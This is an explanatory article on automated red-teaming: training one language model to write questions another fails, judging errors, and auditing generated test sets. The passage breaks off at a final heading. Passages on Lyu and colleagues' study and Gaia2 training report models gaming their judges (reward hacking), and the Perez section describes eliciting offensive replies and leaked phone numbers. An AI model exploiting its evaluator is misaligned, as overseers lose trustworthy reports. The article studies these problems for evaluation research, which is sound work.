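# Training One Model to Find Another's Errors: Generating Hard Test Questions for Language Models

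## What it means to train a model to find another model's errors

Researchers usually test a language model by giving it questions with known answers and counting its mistakes. For a long time people wrote those questions. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained a second language model to write questions that the first one gets wrong. This practice is also called automated red-teaming, adversarial question generation or failure discovery. Developers use it to find a model's weaknesses before its users do, and some then train the model on the questions it failed.

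The *target model* is the model being tested, and the *generator* is the model that writes the questions. The *judge*, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each question is fair and whether the target's answer is an error.

Suppose the generator writes "How many days after 27 February 2024 is 2 March 2024?" and supplies the reference answer, 4. The target model skips the leap day and replies "3". The judge, here a few lines of calendar code, computes 4 and records an error. The generator receives a reward of 1; it would have received 0 if the target had answered correctly. A training step then makes the generator slightly more likely to write similar questions. After enough rounds, it should write many questions about leap days and whatever else the target model gets wrong.

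Without a year, the question "How many days after 27 February is 2 March?" has two right answers, 3 in an ordinary year and 4 in a leap year. If the judge only compares the reply with the generator's reference answer of 4, then "3" counts as an error, and the generator gets the same reward for a defective question as for a good one. A *sound* question is clear and answerable and has a correct reference answer. Much of the difficulty of the method is in rewarding the generator only for sound questions. *Ask-E* (2026), an environment for training a model to write questions of a chosen difficulty, gives a slightly higher reward for a question that is too easy (+0.2) than for one that is too hard (−0.2). The paper's tentative explanation for why this helps is that unclear questions tend to end up in the "too hard" group.

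### The objective

Write $f$ for the target model, $f(x)$ for its answer to a question $x$, and $\ell(x, f(x))$ for the loss, a number that is larger the worse the answer is. The generator, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, defines a probability distribution $G_\phi$ over questions. Training looks for

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G_\phi}\big[\,\ell(x, f(x))\,\big].$$

The target model stays fixed while the generator changes. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the expression equals the *failure rate*, the share of the generator's questions on which the target fails. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines error this way, setting a failure indicator to 1 when a verifier judges that $f(x)$ does not match the reference answer. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) uses a different loss. It revises questions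 to maximise the disagreement between the target and an expert model, so the expert's answer serves as the reference answer even when it is wrong.

The formula has an awkward solution. An average is highest when all the probability sits on the single question with the highest loss, so a generator that has found one question the target always misses can repeat it forever and score perfectly. ProbeLLM, which steers its generator with a tree search instead of retraining it, therefore starts from a different quantity. It sorts failures into failure modes, meaning recurring patterns of error, and caps the credit for each one:

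$$U = \sum_{k} \min\{n_k, m\},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of failures of mode $k$ and $m$ is the cap. With a cap of 5, a hundred leap-day errors are worth 5, and five errors in each of four modes are worth 20. Huang and colleagues concede that this is hard to optimise directly and use it only to guide the design of their search.

In practice, $\ell$ is the judge's verdict, so a generator that maximises it will find questions that the judge grades wrongly as well as questions that the target answers wrongly.

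### Fixed benchmarks, filtered pools and small edits

New test questions are needed because existing benchmarks can stop distinguishing between the leading models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, the same for every model, which makes scores comparable. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks to see whether the top five models' scores still differed by more than statistical noise. They found high or very high saturation, their term for the loss of this ability to tell leading models apart, on 29 of the 60. The proportion rose from 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private.

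MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, is a typical case. Several leading models score above 90 on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that developers of newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, report no MMLU score, but cautions that a developer can have other reasons for leaving a score out. ProbeLLM used MMLU questions as seeds to generate new ones. Huang and colleagues recorded error rates on the new questions of 38% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 68% for Claude-3.5-sonnet, both now older models. These rates don't contradict a high benchmark score, because the search was designed to find errors and kept returning to areas where it had found them.

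It takes less work to filter a large pool of existing questions and keep the ones the target misses. These questions already have reference answers, which somebody has usually checked. But filtering cannot find failures that no existing question tests, and it yields few questions when the target is strong. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can either choose questions from a benchmark or write new ones. The system uses other models' past results to predict how the target will score on questions it has not yet answered. To estimate the target's average score, it picks the question whose result would most reduce the uncertainty of the estimate. To find failures, it picks questions where it predicts an error or where its prediction is very uncertain. These two jobs are worth keeping separate because a set of questions that serves one well will usually serve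 the other badly.

Researchers have also made small changes to existing inputs, such as adding a typo, swapping a character, replacing "What has" with "What's", or adding an irrelevant sentence at the end. If the edit preserves the meaning, the old reference answer still holds, so keeping the question sound takes almost no extra work. Such a test finds little beyond sensitivity to that particular edit. Larger automatic rewrites used to make the question invalid. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) applied a paraphrasing network to paragraph-long quiz questions, and only 3% of the paraphrases were valid. A generator that writes whole questions can expose gaps in knowledge and reasoning that no typo would, but it has to supply its own reference answers, which nobody has checked.

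### Reinforcement learning in outline

The generator's text passes through the target model and the judge before it turns into a reward, and no derivative runs back from a calendar program to the generator's choice of words. Reinforcement learning gets by with the reward alone. The generator samples a batch of questions, each question receives its reward $r(x)$, and the update raises the probability of the text that earned more than a baseline $b$ (often the batch average) and lowers the probability of the rest:

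$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla_\phi \log G_\phi(x)\big].$$

If the target fails two questions in a batch of eight, the average reward is 0.25, so each of those two pushes the generator towards similar text with weight 0.75, and each of the other six pushes it away with weight 0.25. If the target fails none of the eight, every weight is zero and the generator learns nothing from the batch, which is a problem when the target is strong. Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, where "policy" means the model being trained. A common one is GRPO, which takes its baseline from a group of outputs written for the same prompt. Many recipes also subtract a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from the text that the starting model would write. The size of the penalty is a design choice, and *Can Large Reasoning Models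 Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) sets its coefficient to zero so that a model learning mathematics can change freely. Doing this with a generator is riskier, since the penalty may be the main thing keeping its questions readable. The reward can also depend on how often the target fails. *D$^2$Evo* (2026) gives its question writer the full reward when the solver's accuracy on a question falls inside a chosen band, and less on either side of it.

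### Active learning, and a warning from 1992

The idea of deliberately looking for a model's errors is older than language models. It comes partly from active learning, in which a learning algorithm chooses which examples people label. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking the phonemes in one minute of speech can take nearly seven hours. Choosing examples well can save much of this work. In Settles's toy example, a classifier trained on 30 random points reached an accuracy of 0.7, while one trained on 30 points chosen near its own decision boundary reached 0.9.

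One way to choose which examples to label is to pick those where the model's loss is highest, but computing the loss requires the label. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) instead predicted the loss by attaching a small network, the loss prediction module, to an image model. The module takes features from several of the model's intermediate layers and outputs the predicted loss as a single number. It is trained on labelled images, where the true loss is known. It then scores the unlabelled images, people label the 1,000 with the highest predicted losses, and the cycle repeats.

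Their first attempt to train the module, by squared error against the true loss, failed. Losses shrink as the image model learns, and the module ended up tracking the falling scale. So Yoo and Kweon trained it on pairs. If image $i$ has a higher true loss than image $j$, the module pays

$$\max\big(0,\; -(\hat l_i - \hat l_j) + \xi\big),$$

which is zero only when its prediction $\hat l_i$ exceeds $\hat l_j$ by at least the margin $\xi$. This teaches the module to rank images by difficulty, and a ranking is all that the selection needs. The method beat earlier ones on image classification, object detection and human pose estimation.

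Ioannou, Passali and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, apply the same principle to text without a separate predictor. Their method, LOBSTER, computes the summarising model's loss on documents that already have reference summaries and keeps those with the highest loss. It then thins the unlabelled documents to a representative pool, because similarity search alone kept returning clusters of near-duplicates, and selects the documents in that pool closest in meaning to any single hard case. LOBSTER was competitive on summary quality throughout, but rival methods did better on some combinations of dataset and model. Its clear advantage is speed. In one setting it picked a batch in 1.6 seconds, while the slowest rival took 1,064. Ioannou and colleagues also found random selection surprisingly competitive once the labelling budget was large,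 which is a good reason to include a random baseline in any study of hard examples.

In both methods, every selected item is a real photograph or document. In another branch of active learning, the learner makes up its own queries. Baum and Lang had good results with such a method in simulation, where an artificial network defined the right answers. In an attempt reported in 1992, they tried it on handwritten digits, with people supplying the labels. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed.

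The algorithm produced blurry pictures because it was searching for the boundary between two categories, where images look least like a clear 5 or a clear 7. A generator of test questions runs the same risk, because it searches for questions the target gets wrong, and questions with no right answer easily meet that criterion.

Better image generation did not solve the problem. In *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, Zhu and Bento (2017) used a neural image generator to write the queries. Their labellers could not confidently identify most of the cats and dogs it produced, so Zhu and Bento switched to cars and horses. On digits, when training and test images came from the same collection, accuracy began to fall after about 100 examples. Zhu and Bento suspect that the generator was producing many similar images near the boundary. Yet when the test digits came from another collection, 350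 examples were enough to beat a classifier trained on all 11,000 real images, so made-up queries can work. They also worked for a laboratory robot, described by Settles, that designed its own yeast experiments at a hundredth of the cost of running random ones. The label was whether the yeast grew, so no person had to recognise anything. ProbeLLM similarly uses only questions with verifiable answers, and gives its generator web search and a Python interpreter for checking them.

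### From people who trick models to models that do

The other source is *red-teaming*, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. People did this before models did, and the study by Wallace and colleagues is a good example. They recruited question writers for Quizbowl, a trivia contest whose paragraph-long questions move from obscure clues to easy ones. As a writer typed, an interface displayed the target system's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had led to them. In one example, the answer was Johannes Brahms. The first draft named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, whose name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, and the system answered correctly at once. When the writer instead described Pohl by his job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and added details about the theme he had shown Brahms, the system guessed Chopin.

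In this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Wallace and colleagues then tested the questions on people, a step many later studies skip. Quizbowl players answered 89.7% of a sample of the trick questions correctly, against 84.2% of ordinary championship questions, a difference that chance could explain. The accuracy of one neural model fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, even though the questions had been written to fool a different system, one based on text search. Without the human results, the drop could have meant only that the questions were bad. Questions aimed at the search-based system also fooled the neural models, but those aimed at a neural model had little effect on the search-based system, so a question's difficulty depends partly on which system its writer was trying to fool.

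It also depends on the year, because a set of trick questions is fixed once published, like any other benchmark. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, compared four sets of questions by how much better skilled people did on them than models, with a discount for questions on which human experts disagreed. The Quizbowl set scored highest with the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years.

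Stronger models also made the writers' job harder, and the quality of the questions fell. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, ran a similar contest against language models and judged 57% of the questions from trivia experts and 38% of those from college students acceptable. One rejected question asked which 1987 hit song has a line that rhymes with "ketchup". The intended answer was "Never Gonna Give You Up", but many other songs would fit. The writers knew what a fair question looks like, but some still wrote vague ones to beat a strong opponent. A generator trained only on the target's failures has less to keep it from doing the same. This situation arose when researchers, including Perez and colleagues in 2022, had a language model write the questions instead of relying on volunteers.

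### What to ask of such a test

Take a report that a target model failed 60% of the questions a generator wrote for it. What has anyone learned?

The meaning of the 60% figure depends first on whether the errors are real. Some may come from ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, or correct replies that the judge misread. Readers can't tell how many errors are real unless the report gives the number that an independent check confirmed.

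Even if all six hundred failures in a thousand questions hold up, they could reflect six hundred different weaknesses or a single weakness repeated with the names changed. The 60% failure rate also doesn't estimate how often the target fails its users, because the generator's questions are very different from the *natural distribution*, the mix of questions that the target receives in real use. Importance weighting can sometimes correct for such a mismatch, but only under conditions that a trained generator can easily violate.

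Training the target on these questions might also improve its performance on other things, which researchers call *transfer*. Active learning gives some reason to hope for this, since models trained on examples chosen for high loss improved on test items they had never seen. But those examples were real and usually came from the same collection as the test items, whereas the generator makes up its questions. A target trained on questions about leap days may learn only how to handle leap days.

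## Defining an error and checking that it is real

An error on a generated question is real only if the question is sound and the target's answer is wrong. Most judges compare the answer with a reference or a rule without checking the question. That is usually reasonable for an exam that people have written and proofread, but nobody proofreads a generator's questions unless the test designer arranges it.

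### Ways to decide that an answer is wrong

The most dependable judge is a program that computes the right answer itself, like the calendar code in the leap-day example. It takes almost no compute per question, and confident wording doesn't affect it. But it works only where the answer can be computed, and somebody has to turn the question into a computation. If the question is about working days and the program counts all days, the program will be wrong every time.

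A designer can also build the question from its answer. For example, the designer can choose 2 and 3 as the roots of a quadratic, multiply out $(x - 2)(x - 3)$, and ask for the roots of $x^2 - 5x + 6$. The reference answer is then correct by construction. However, someone has to write the templates, and the questions can test only what the templates express. Defects can return if a language model rewrites the question in more natural prose and drops a condition.

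Both methods still require reading the target's reply, and this step causes some errors. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared a rule-based checker for mathematics with a blind review by hand. The two agreed on 195 of 200 replies. In the other five, the answer was correct but was not in the box that the checker looked for.

Many questions have no computable answer, so researchers ask a stronger model to judge. A judge given a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers match, but otherwise it has to work out the answer itself. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites a finding by Krumdick and colleagues that model judges struggle to assess correctness without a reference when they cannot answer the question themselves. This is a problem when testing a strong target, because the judge will often fail on the same questions as the target.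 High agreement with human labels in a small trial is also weak evidence that a judge is reliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge on 15 cases until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 cases.

A trained classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into fixed categories, is even cheaper. Red-teaming researchers use it mostly to decide whether a reply is harmful, and it misses whatever its categories leave out. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 replies, collected while an automated attack tried to get harmful answers from two older Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand. By the human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on one model and 5.0% on the other,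 while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of these disagreements were plain mistakes. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 replies from the newer Llama model that the human had not counted, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It also had no category for misinformation, so it missed most of the fake news. Another classifier missed 16 of the newer model's 26 real failures. A researcher would have judged the newer Llama model the weaker of the two models using the first classifier and the stronger using the second. Results also depended on the threshold. When a judge scored harm from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. A model judge that answered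 yes or no using written criteria came closest to the human labels.

Human review is the usual standard of comparison, but it is slow and expensive. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) rely on classifiers and model judges because their datasets are too large to review by hand, and one runs three evaluators side by side. Human reviewers also miss errors. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about a country they know nothing about.

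### Software tests, where a program can check the question

Errors are easiest to define and check in computer code, because a program can check both the question and the answer. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a generator of software tests, each consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should return for it. The generator reads a programming problem and a faulty solution written by GPT-4o-mini, then writes a test to expose the fault. The faulty solution serves as the target's answer.

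For each problem, Li and colleagues kept a correct solution, which they call the gold program. The judge runs the gold program on the generator's input and compares the result with the generator's stated output. If they match, the test is correct. The judge then runs the faulty program on the same input, and if that program crashes or returns a different output, the test has found a bug. The generator receives one reward for a correct test and another if that test also finds a bug.

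Without that condition, the generator could earn its reward by giving wrong expected outputs. Suppose the problem is to return the largest number in a list, and the faulty program starts its running maximum at 0. The input $[-3, -1]$ with the expected output $-1$ exposes the bug, because the program returns 0. The program would also fail a test with the input $[5, 2]$ and the expected output 7, but so would every correct program, because the correct answer is 5.

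Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stated the correct output in 27% of its tests, and 14% of its tests were both correct and able to expose the bug. Training raised these figures to 74% and 37%. GPT-4-turbo, a much larger model without this training, reached 41% and 23%. About a quarter of the trained generator's tests still had a wrong expected output, even though training directly rewarded correct outputs.

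Li and colleagues also tested different rewards on a simpler version of the system. One variant separately rewarded correct outputs and inputs that exposed the bug when paired with the gold program's output. With this reward, 63% of inputs exposed a bug, compared with about 47% under the other rewards. But only 45% of the stated outputs were correct, compared with 66% to 68%, and the share of usable tests stayed at about 30% under every reward. Inputs that break programs tend to be corner cases, where the generator has trouble predicting the right output.

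The full system replaces easy bugs with harder ones. When the generator can already expose a faulty program, a second model writes new programs until one passes the generator's test but still fails a set of human-written tests. Raising the maximum number of attempts from 10 to 30 raised the share of bug-exposing inputs from 48.0% to 49.9% but lowered the share of correct outputs from 74.1% to 70.7%. Pushing for difficulty therefore made the outputs less accurate, even though the judge checks each question by running code.

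When the gold program is available, a wrong expected output does little harm because the judge can discard the test. A history question has no such program, so the same mistake would go undetected. The program check can also accept invalid tests because it compares only outputs. A test with an input list longer than the problem allows could count as exposing a bug, even though the faulty program was never required to handle such a list.

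### Why a search for errors collects faulty questions

Suppose 2% of 10,000 generated questions, or 200, are faulty because they are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. A capable target will usually give a sensible answer that doesn't match the reference, so the judge might mark it wrong on 90% of them, or 180. If the target errs on 4% of the 9,800 sound questions, it makes 392 real errors. The judge has then marked 572 errors, 31% of which come from faulty questions.

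Now the target improves and errs on only 1% of the sound questions. The real errors fall to 98, and the 180 false ones stay where they were, so 65% of the marked errors now come from faulty questions. In general, if a share $f$ of the questions is faulty, the target is marked wrong on a share $g$ of those, and it errs on a share $e$ of the sound ones, then the faulty share of the marked errors is

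$$\frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)\,e}.$$

As the target improves and $e$ falls towards zero, this fraction rises towards 1, so a larger share of the target's apparent errors are mistakes by the question writer.

A check on the questions helps. Suppose it removes 80% of the faulty questions and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones.

| | Real errors | False errors from faulty questions | Faulty share of marked errors |
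|---|---|---|---|
| Target errs on 4% of sound questions | 392 | 180 | 31% |
| Target errs on 1% of sound questions | 98 | 180 | 65% |
| Target errs on 1%, after the check | 93 | 36 | 28% |

The last row assumes that the check discards sound questions at random, which is optimistic. A common check is to ask several strong models the question and reject it if they agree on an answer other than the reference. This catches wrong references but also discards sound questions that every strong model gets wrong, which are the ones a tester most wants to keep. If the check removed half of the 98 real errors, the faulty share would be 42% instead of 28%.

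### What happened to Humanity's Last Exam

This selection also happens without a trained generator. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from academic experts. The organisers kept questions that leading models had failed. Expert reviewers then checked those questions, but they did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. A wrong reference answer therefore helped a question pass the first stage, and the review was not designed to catch the error.

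Soon after, in 2025, Scale AI, one of the two organisers, announced a bounty for reports of major errors in the questions. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, then checked the chemistry and biology questions with a mix of human and AI review. It found that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. From their own audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the reference answer on 15.4% of questions overall and 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar rate in physics, where 16 of 99 closely examined questions had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

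These percentages measure slightly different things, and some of the spread comes from differences in what counts as an error. For example, the answer to one physics question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles, which the question doesn't give. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong. This could be classed as a wrong reference answer or an incomplete question, but either way it shouldn't count as an error by the target model.

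In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the available experts could not settle them. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so not all 1,143 questions had caused models to be marked wrongly. One that did was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a small model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question asked what fraction of proposals is accepted if both are the same model. The reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware rounding makes the two copies differ slightly. By the definition of the method the answer is exactly 1, so a model that understood the method was marked wrong.

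Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the questions whose wording or reference answer they had changed, which gives a rough check on the 90% in the arithmetic above. The seven models with detailed results were marked wrong on 80% to 92% of the original versions and 48% to 57% of the corrected ones. Over the full exam, the corrections raised scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. These results call for some caution because the team used models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions were flawed and how to repair them. This could bias the corrected answers towards those that models give, although human experts made the final decisions.

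The results also suggest that a human auditor should first reread the confident answers marked as errors. On the original versions of the changed questions, models were often confident in answers that were marked wrong, and the mismatch between confidence and score shrank after the corrections. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures that mismatch, fell from 63 to 28.

These problems occur beyond a single exam. Phang and colleagues had earlier found that selecting examples that models get wrong favours examples on which human annotators disagree.

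### What a trained generator does with the same check

Humanity's Last Exam selected from questions that people had already written. Training a generator with a reward changes what it writes, so the 2% does not stay constant.

Suppose the generator receives a reward of 1 for each marked error that passes the earlier check, which catches 80% of faulty questions. A faulty question passes with probability 0.2 and is then marked as an error with probability 0.9, so its average reward is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. An average sound question passes with probability 0.95, and the target errs on it 1% of the time, so its average reward is 0.0095. Because the reward for a faulty question is about nineteen times as large, training will steadily increase the share of faulty questions, even though the same check reduced that share to 28% in a fixed pool.

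The obvious repair is to charge the generator a penalty $c$ for each question the check rejects. A faulty question then earns $0.18 - 0.8c$ on average, which is negative only if $c$ is above 0.225. (Sound questions that the check rejects by mistake pay the penalty too, so the exact point at which a faulty question becomes worse than an average sound one is slightly higher, at 0.227.) For a check that catches a share $d$ of faulty questions, the condition is

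$$c > \frac{g\,(1-d)}{d}.$$

ATGen's execution check catches nearly every wrong output, so $d$ is close to 1 and almost any penalty is enough. Even giving those outputs zero reward works, as long as the generator can earn a positive reward for correct tests.

However, the 80% figure is an average over many kinds of faulty question. Suppose the check catches nearly all wrong reference answers but only 10% of questions that leave out a necessary year. The penalty would have to exceed 8.1 to deter those questions. But because the check wrongly rejects one in twenty sound questions, they would then receive an average penalty of about 0.4, and the generator would learn to write only bland questions that the check never rejects. Raising the penalty therefore doesn't make up for a kind of fault the check usually misses, and someone has to identify that fault.

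Lyu and colleagues studied which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first during training. They trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, with a model judge as its only source of reward. The model wrote answers rather than questions, but it too could earn reward by exploiting the judge instead of doing the task. The judges had known flaws, and some accepted certain empty or formulaic replies as correct. For each kind of reply, Lyu and colleagues calculated what they call exposure, which is how often the model produced the reply before training multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In the 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it always exploited the kind of reply with the highest exposure first. The kind that the judge wrongly accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

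A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would learn to exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, yet the model learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited a less accurate judge, at 93.3%, in only one of three runs. When the researchers added a rule to block one flaw, the model found another in all four runs they tried.

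Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the model rarely earned a reward legitimately. A worthless reply that the judge accepted was therefore often the only rewarded one in its group and had a large effect on the update. A generator faces the same problem when its target is strong. Most of the generator's sound questions earn no reward, so when a faulty one is accepted, it largely determines the update.

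One limitation is that the small model almost never produced the worthless replies by itself (19 times in about 175,000), so the researchers first trained it to produce them occasionally. In the control runs without this preparation, nothing happened within 300 training steps. Generators probably don't need such preparation, because writing an unclear question is an ordinary mistake. The idea of exposure is therefore useful before training starts. Developers can sample a few thousand questions from the untrained generator, sort the faulty ones by kind, and measure how often each kind gets past the check. The first kind to fix is the one with the highest product of frequency and pass rate.

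A model can also learn to exploit its judge without being set up to do so. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its output with complicated material that overwhelmed the model judge and drew false passes. Adding a check on style stopped this. Optimising against a judge can also produce mostly genuine successes. In *AgenticRed* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, human reviewers confirmed 91% of the successes the judge reported. The rate of false successes therefore has to be measured for each generator and judge.

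### How to audit a set of generated questions

The first requirement is a judge that was not used in training. If the failure rate on the same answers is 60% according to the training judge but 35% according to an independent one, the generator has probably learned some of the first judge's mistakes. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because models share blind spots. *Blind Spots Travel* found that a doubt shared by several judges carried over into the model they trained, and that combining the judges into a jury did not remove it. Ideally, the second judge uses a different method, such as running code when the first judge only read the answer.

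It also helps to test the judges on cases whose status is already known. Gaia2 checked that its verifier could distinguish changes that kept a correct sequence of actions correct from changes that made it incorrect. An auditor of generated questions can do the same by deleting a necessary condition from a sound question or altering its reference answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a test suite that accidentally included a case no honest agent could pass. Some runs passed it, which showed that they had cheated.

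People then have to check a random sample that includes passes as well as failures. Rechecking only the marked errors can show how many are false, but it can't reveal errors that the judge missed. If the recheck is automatic, even the count of false errors is doubtful. *REPRO* (2026) acknowledges that re-scoring the cases its judge had accepted can reveal false positives but can't put a limit on their rate, because the same judge had steered the search.

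Each reviewer should decide whether the question is clear and answerable, and work out the answer where possible, before seeing the target's reply or the reference answer. Someone who sees the reference first will tend to find reasons why it is right. Zhai and colleagues' procedure is a good model for the rest of the review. They judged the question and the answer separately, which shows whether to repair the generator or the judge, and they allowed "uncertain" as a verdict instead of forcing every case into right or wrong.

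Suppose the generator writes 1,000 questions and the judge marks the target wrong on 600. Reviewers take 120 of those 600 and 80 of the 400 passes, all at random. They confirm 90 of the 120 marked errors, or 75%, and find 4 missed errors among the 80 passes, or 5%. The corrected failure rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.47.$$

With a sample of this size, the corrected 47% has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. The uncorrected 60% would have a margin of only three points because it ignores the judge's mistakes, and that interval excludes 47%. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected figure comes from the marked errors, so any further review should focus on them. If reviewers are unsure about some cases, the auditor can calculate the figure twice, counting all of those cases as real errors and then none of them, and report the range.

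A related method reuses what is already known about a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let $M$ be the share of answers marked wrong, $s$ the probability that the judge marks a real error, and $a$ the probability that it marks an error where there is none. Then the real failure rate $R$ is

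$$R = \frac{M - a}{s - a}.$$

In the example above, reviewers found 94 real errors, of which the judge had marked 90, and 106 cases without one, of which it had marked 30. So $s = 0.957$, $a = 0.283$, and $R$ is again 0.47. This method also needs human labels for both kinds of case, real errors to estimate $s$ and cases without one to estimate $a$. Its interval is wider here, about nine points either way. Its advantage is that $s$ and $a$ can be estimated on a different set of questions, if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets.

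That assumption is risky with a trained generator, because training searches for questions on which the judge's error rates are higher than usual. The rates vary even without such a search. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $s - a$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The same judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on another's. Because the formula divides by this number, a small mismatch in the rates causes a large error when the judge is weak. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing the judge's error rates between two models made the better model appear worse with high confidence. The human sample should therefore come from the same generator and target as the failure rate it corrects, and the auditor should draw a new sample after either model is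 trained further.

All of this assumes that the reviewers are right, which the history of Humanity's Last Exam gives some reason to doubt. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that mistakes in the human labels carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. These estimates can be corrected if the reviewers' own error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's, given the true answer. The second condition is hard to meet, because a plausible but wrong reference answer can fool a person and a model in the same way. A more practical defence is to have two experts answer each sampled question separately, before either sees the reference answer. Their rate of disagreement belongs in the published result next to the corrected failure rate.

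## Building the generator: prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Once testers have a working judge, they can build the generator. The method that takes the least effort is to ask an existing language model for questions, and the most aggressive is to retrain a model by reinforcement learning until the target fails often. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried both methods, and two in between, on the same target in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*.

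The target was a chatbot that DeepMind had made by giving a hand-written prompt to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was also the generator. The researchers were looking for offensive replies rather than wrong answers, so the questions needed no reference answers. A question was valid if it contained a question mark. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that the team had fine-tuned on conversations where people tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability that each reply was offensive.

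### Asking a model for questions

Prompting needs no training. Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the text "List of questions to ask someone:", followed by the number 1, and let it continue. They cut off each continuation after the first question mark and sampled until they had half a million different questions. The judge marked 18,444 of the target model's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

This method needs one query to the target per question, and the tester only has to send text and read the reply. The tester can also target a new behaviour by changing the prompt, and finding a new prompt usually took the team only a few minutes. When they asked for questions about a person's phone number, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. Some of the numbers were real, including a US suicide hotline that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context.

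The 18,444 cases are replies the judge flagged, and it was probably wrong about some of them. On labelled conversations, the judge was right 84.5% of the time. Those conversations were full of provocations, so the judge may be much more accurate on replies to ordinary questions. But if it flagged even 2% of harmless replies, nearly 10,000 of the 18,444 would be false positives. Perez and colleagues advise using a classifier with many false positives only to pick out candidates, which people or other classifiers then check.

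### Reusing questions that worked

The next method puts successful questions into the prompt as examples, so that the generator writes more like them. Perez and colleagues drew five examples at a time from the half million questions. They drew each question with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ was the judge's score for the reply and $T = 0.1$. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1. The random draw kept the prompts varied, and the share of offensive replies rose to 7.7%.

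The tester still needs only text access to both models, so the generator can be a commercial model whose weights are secret. The tester also has to run a first batch of queries large enough to contain some successes.

A smaller generator, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, did surprisingly well. Lowering $T$ to 0.001 raised the rate from 4.3% for plain prompting to 13.4%, with no loss of variety. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%. Much of the gain may have come from provoking the chatbot more crudely, which reveals less about how it responds to polite users.

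### Fine-tuning on the successes

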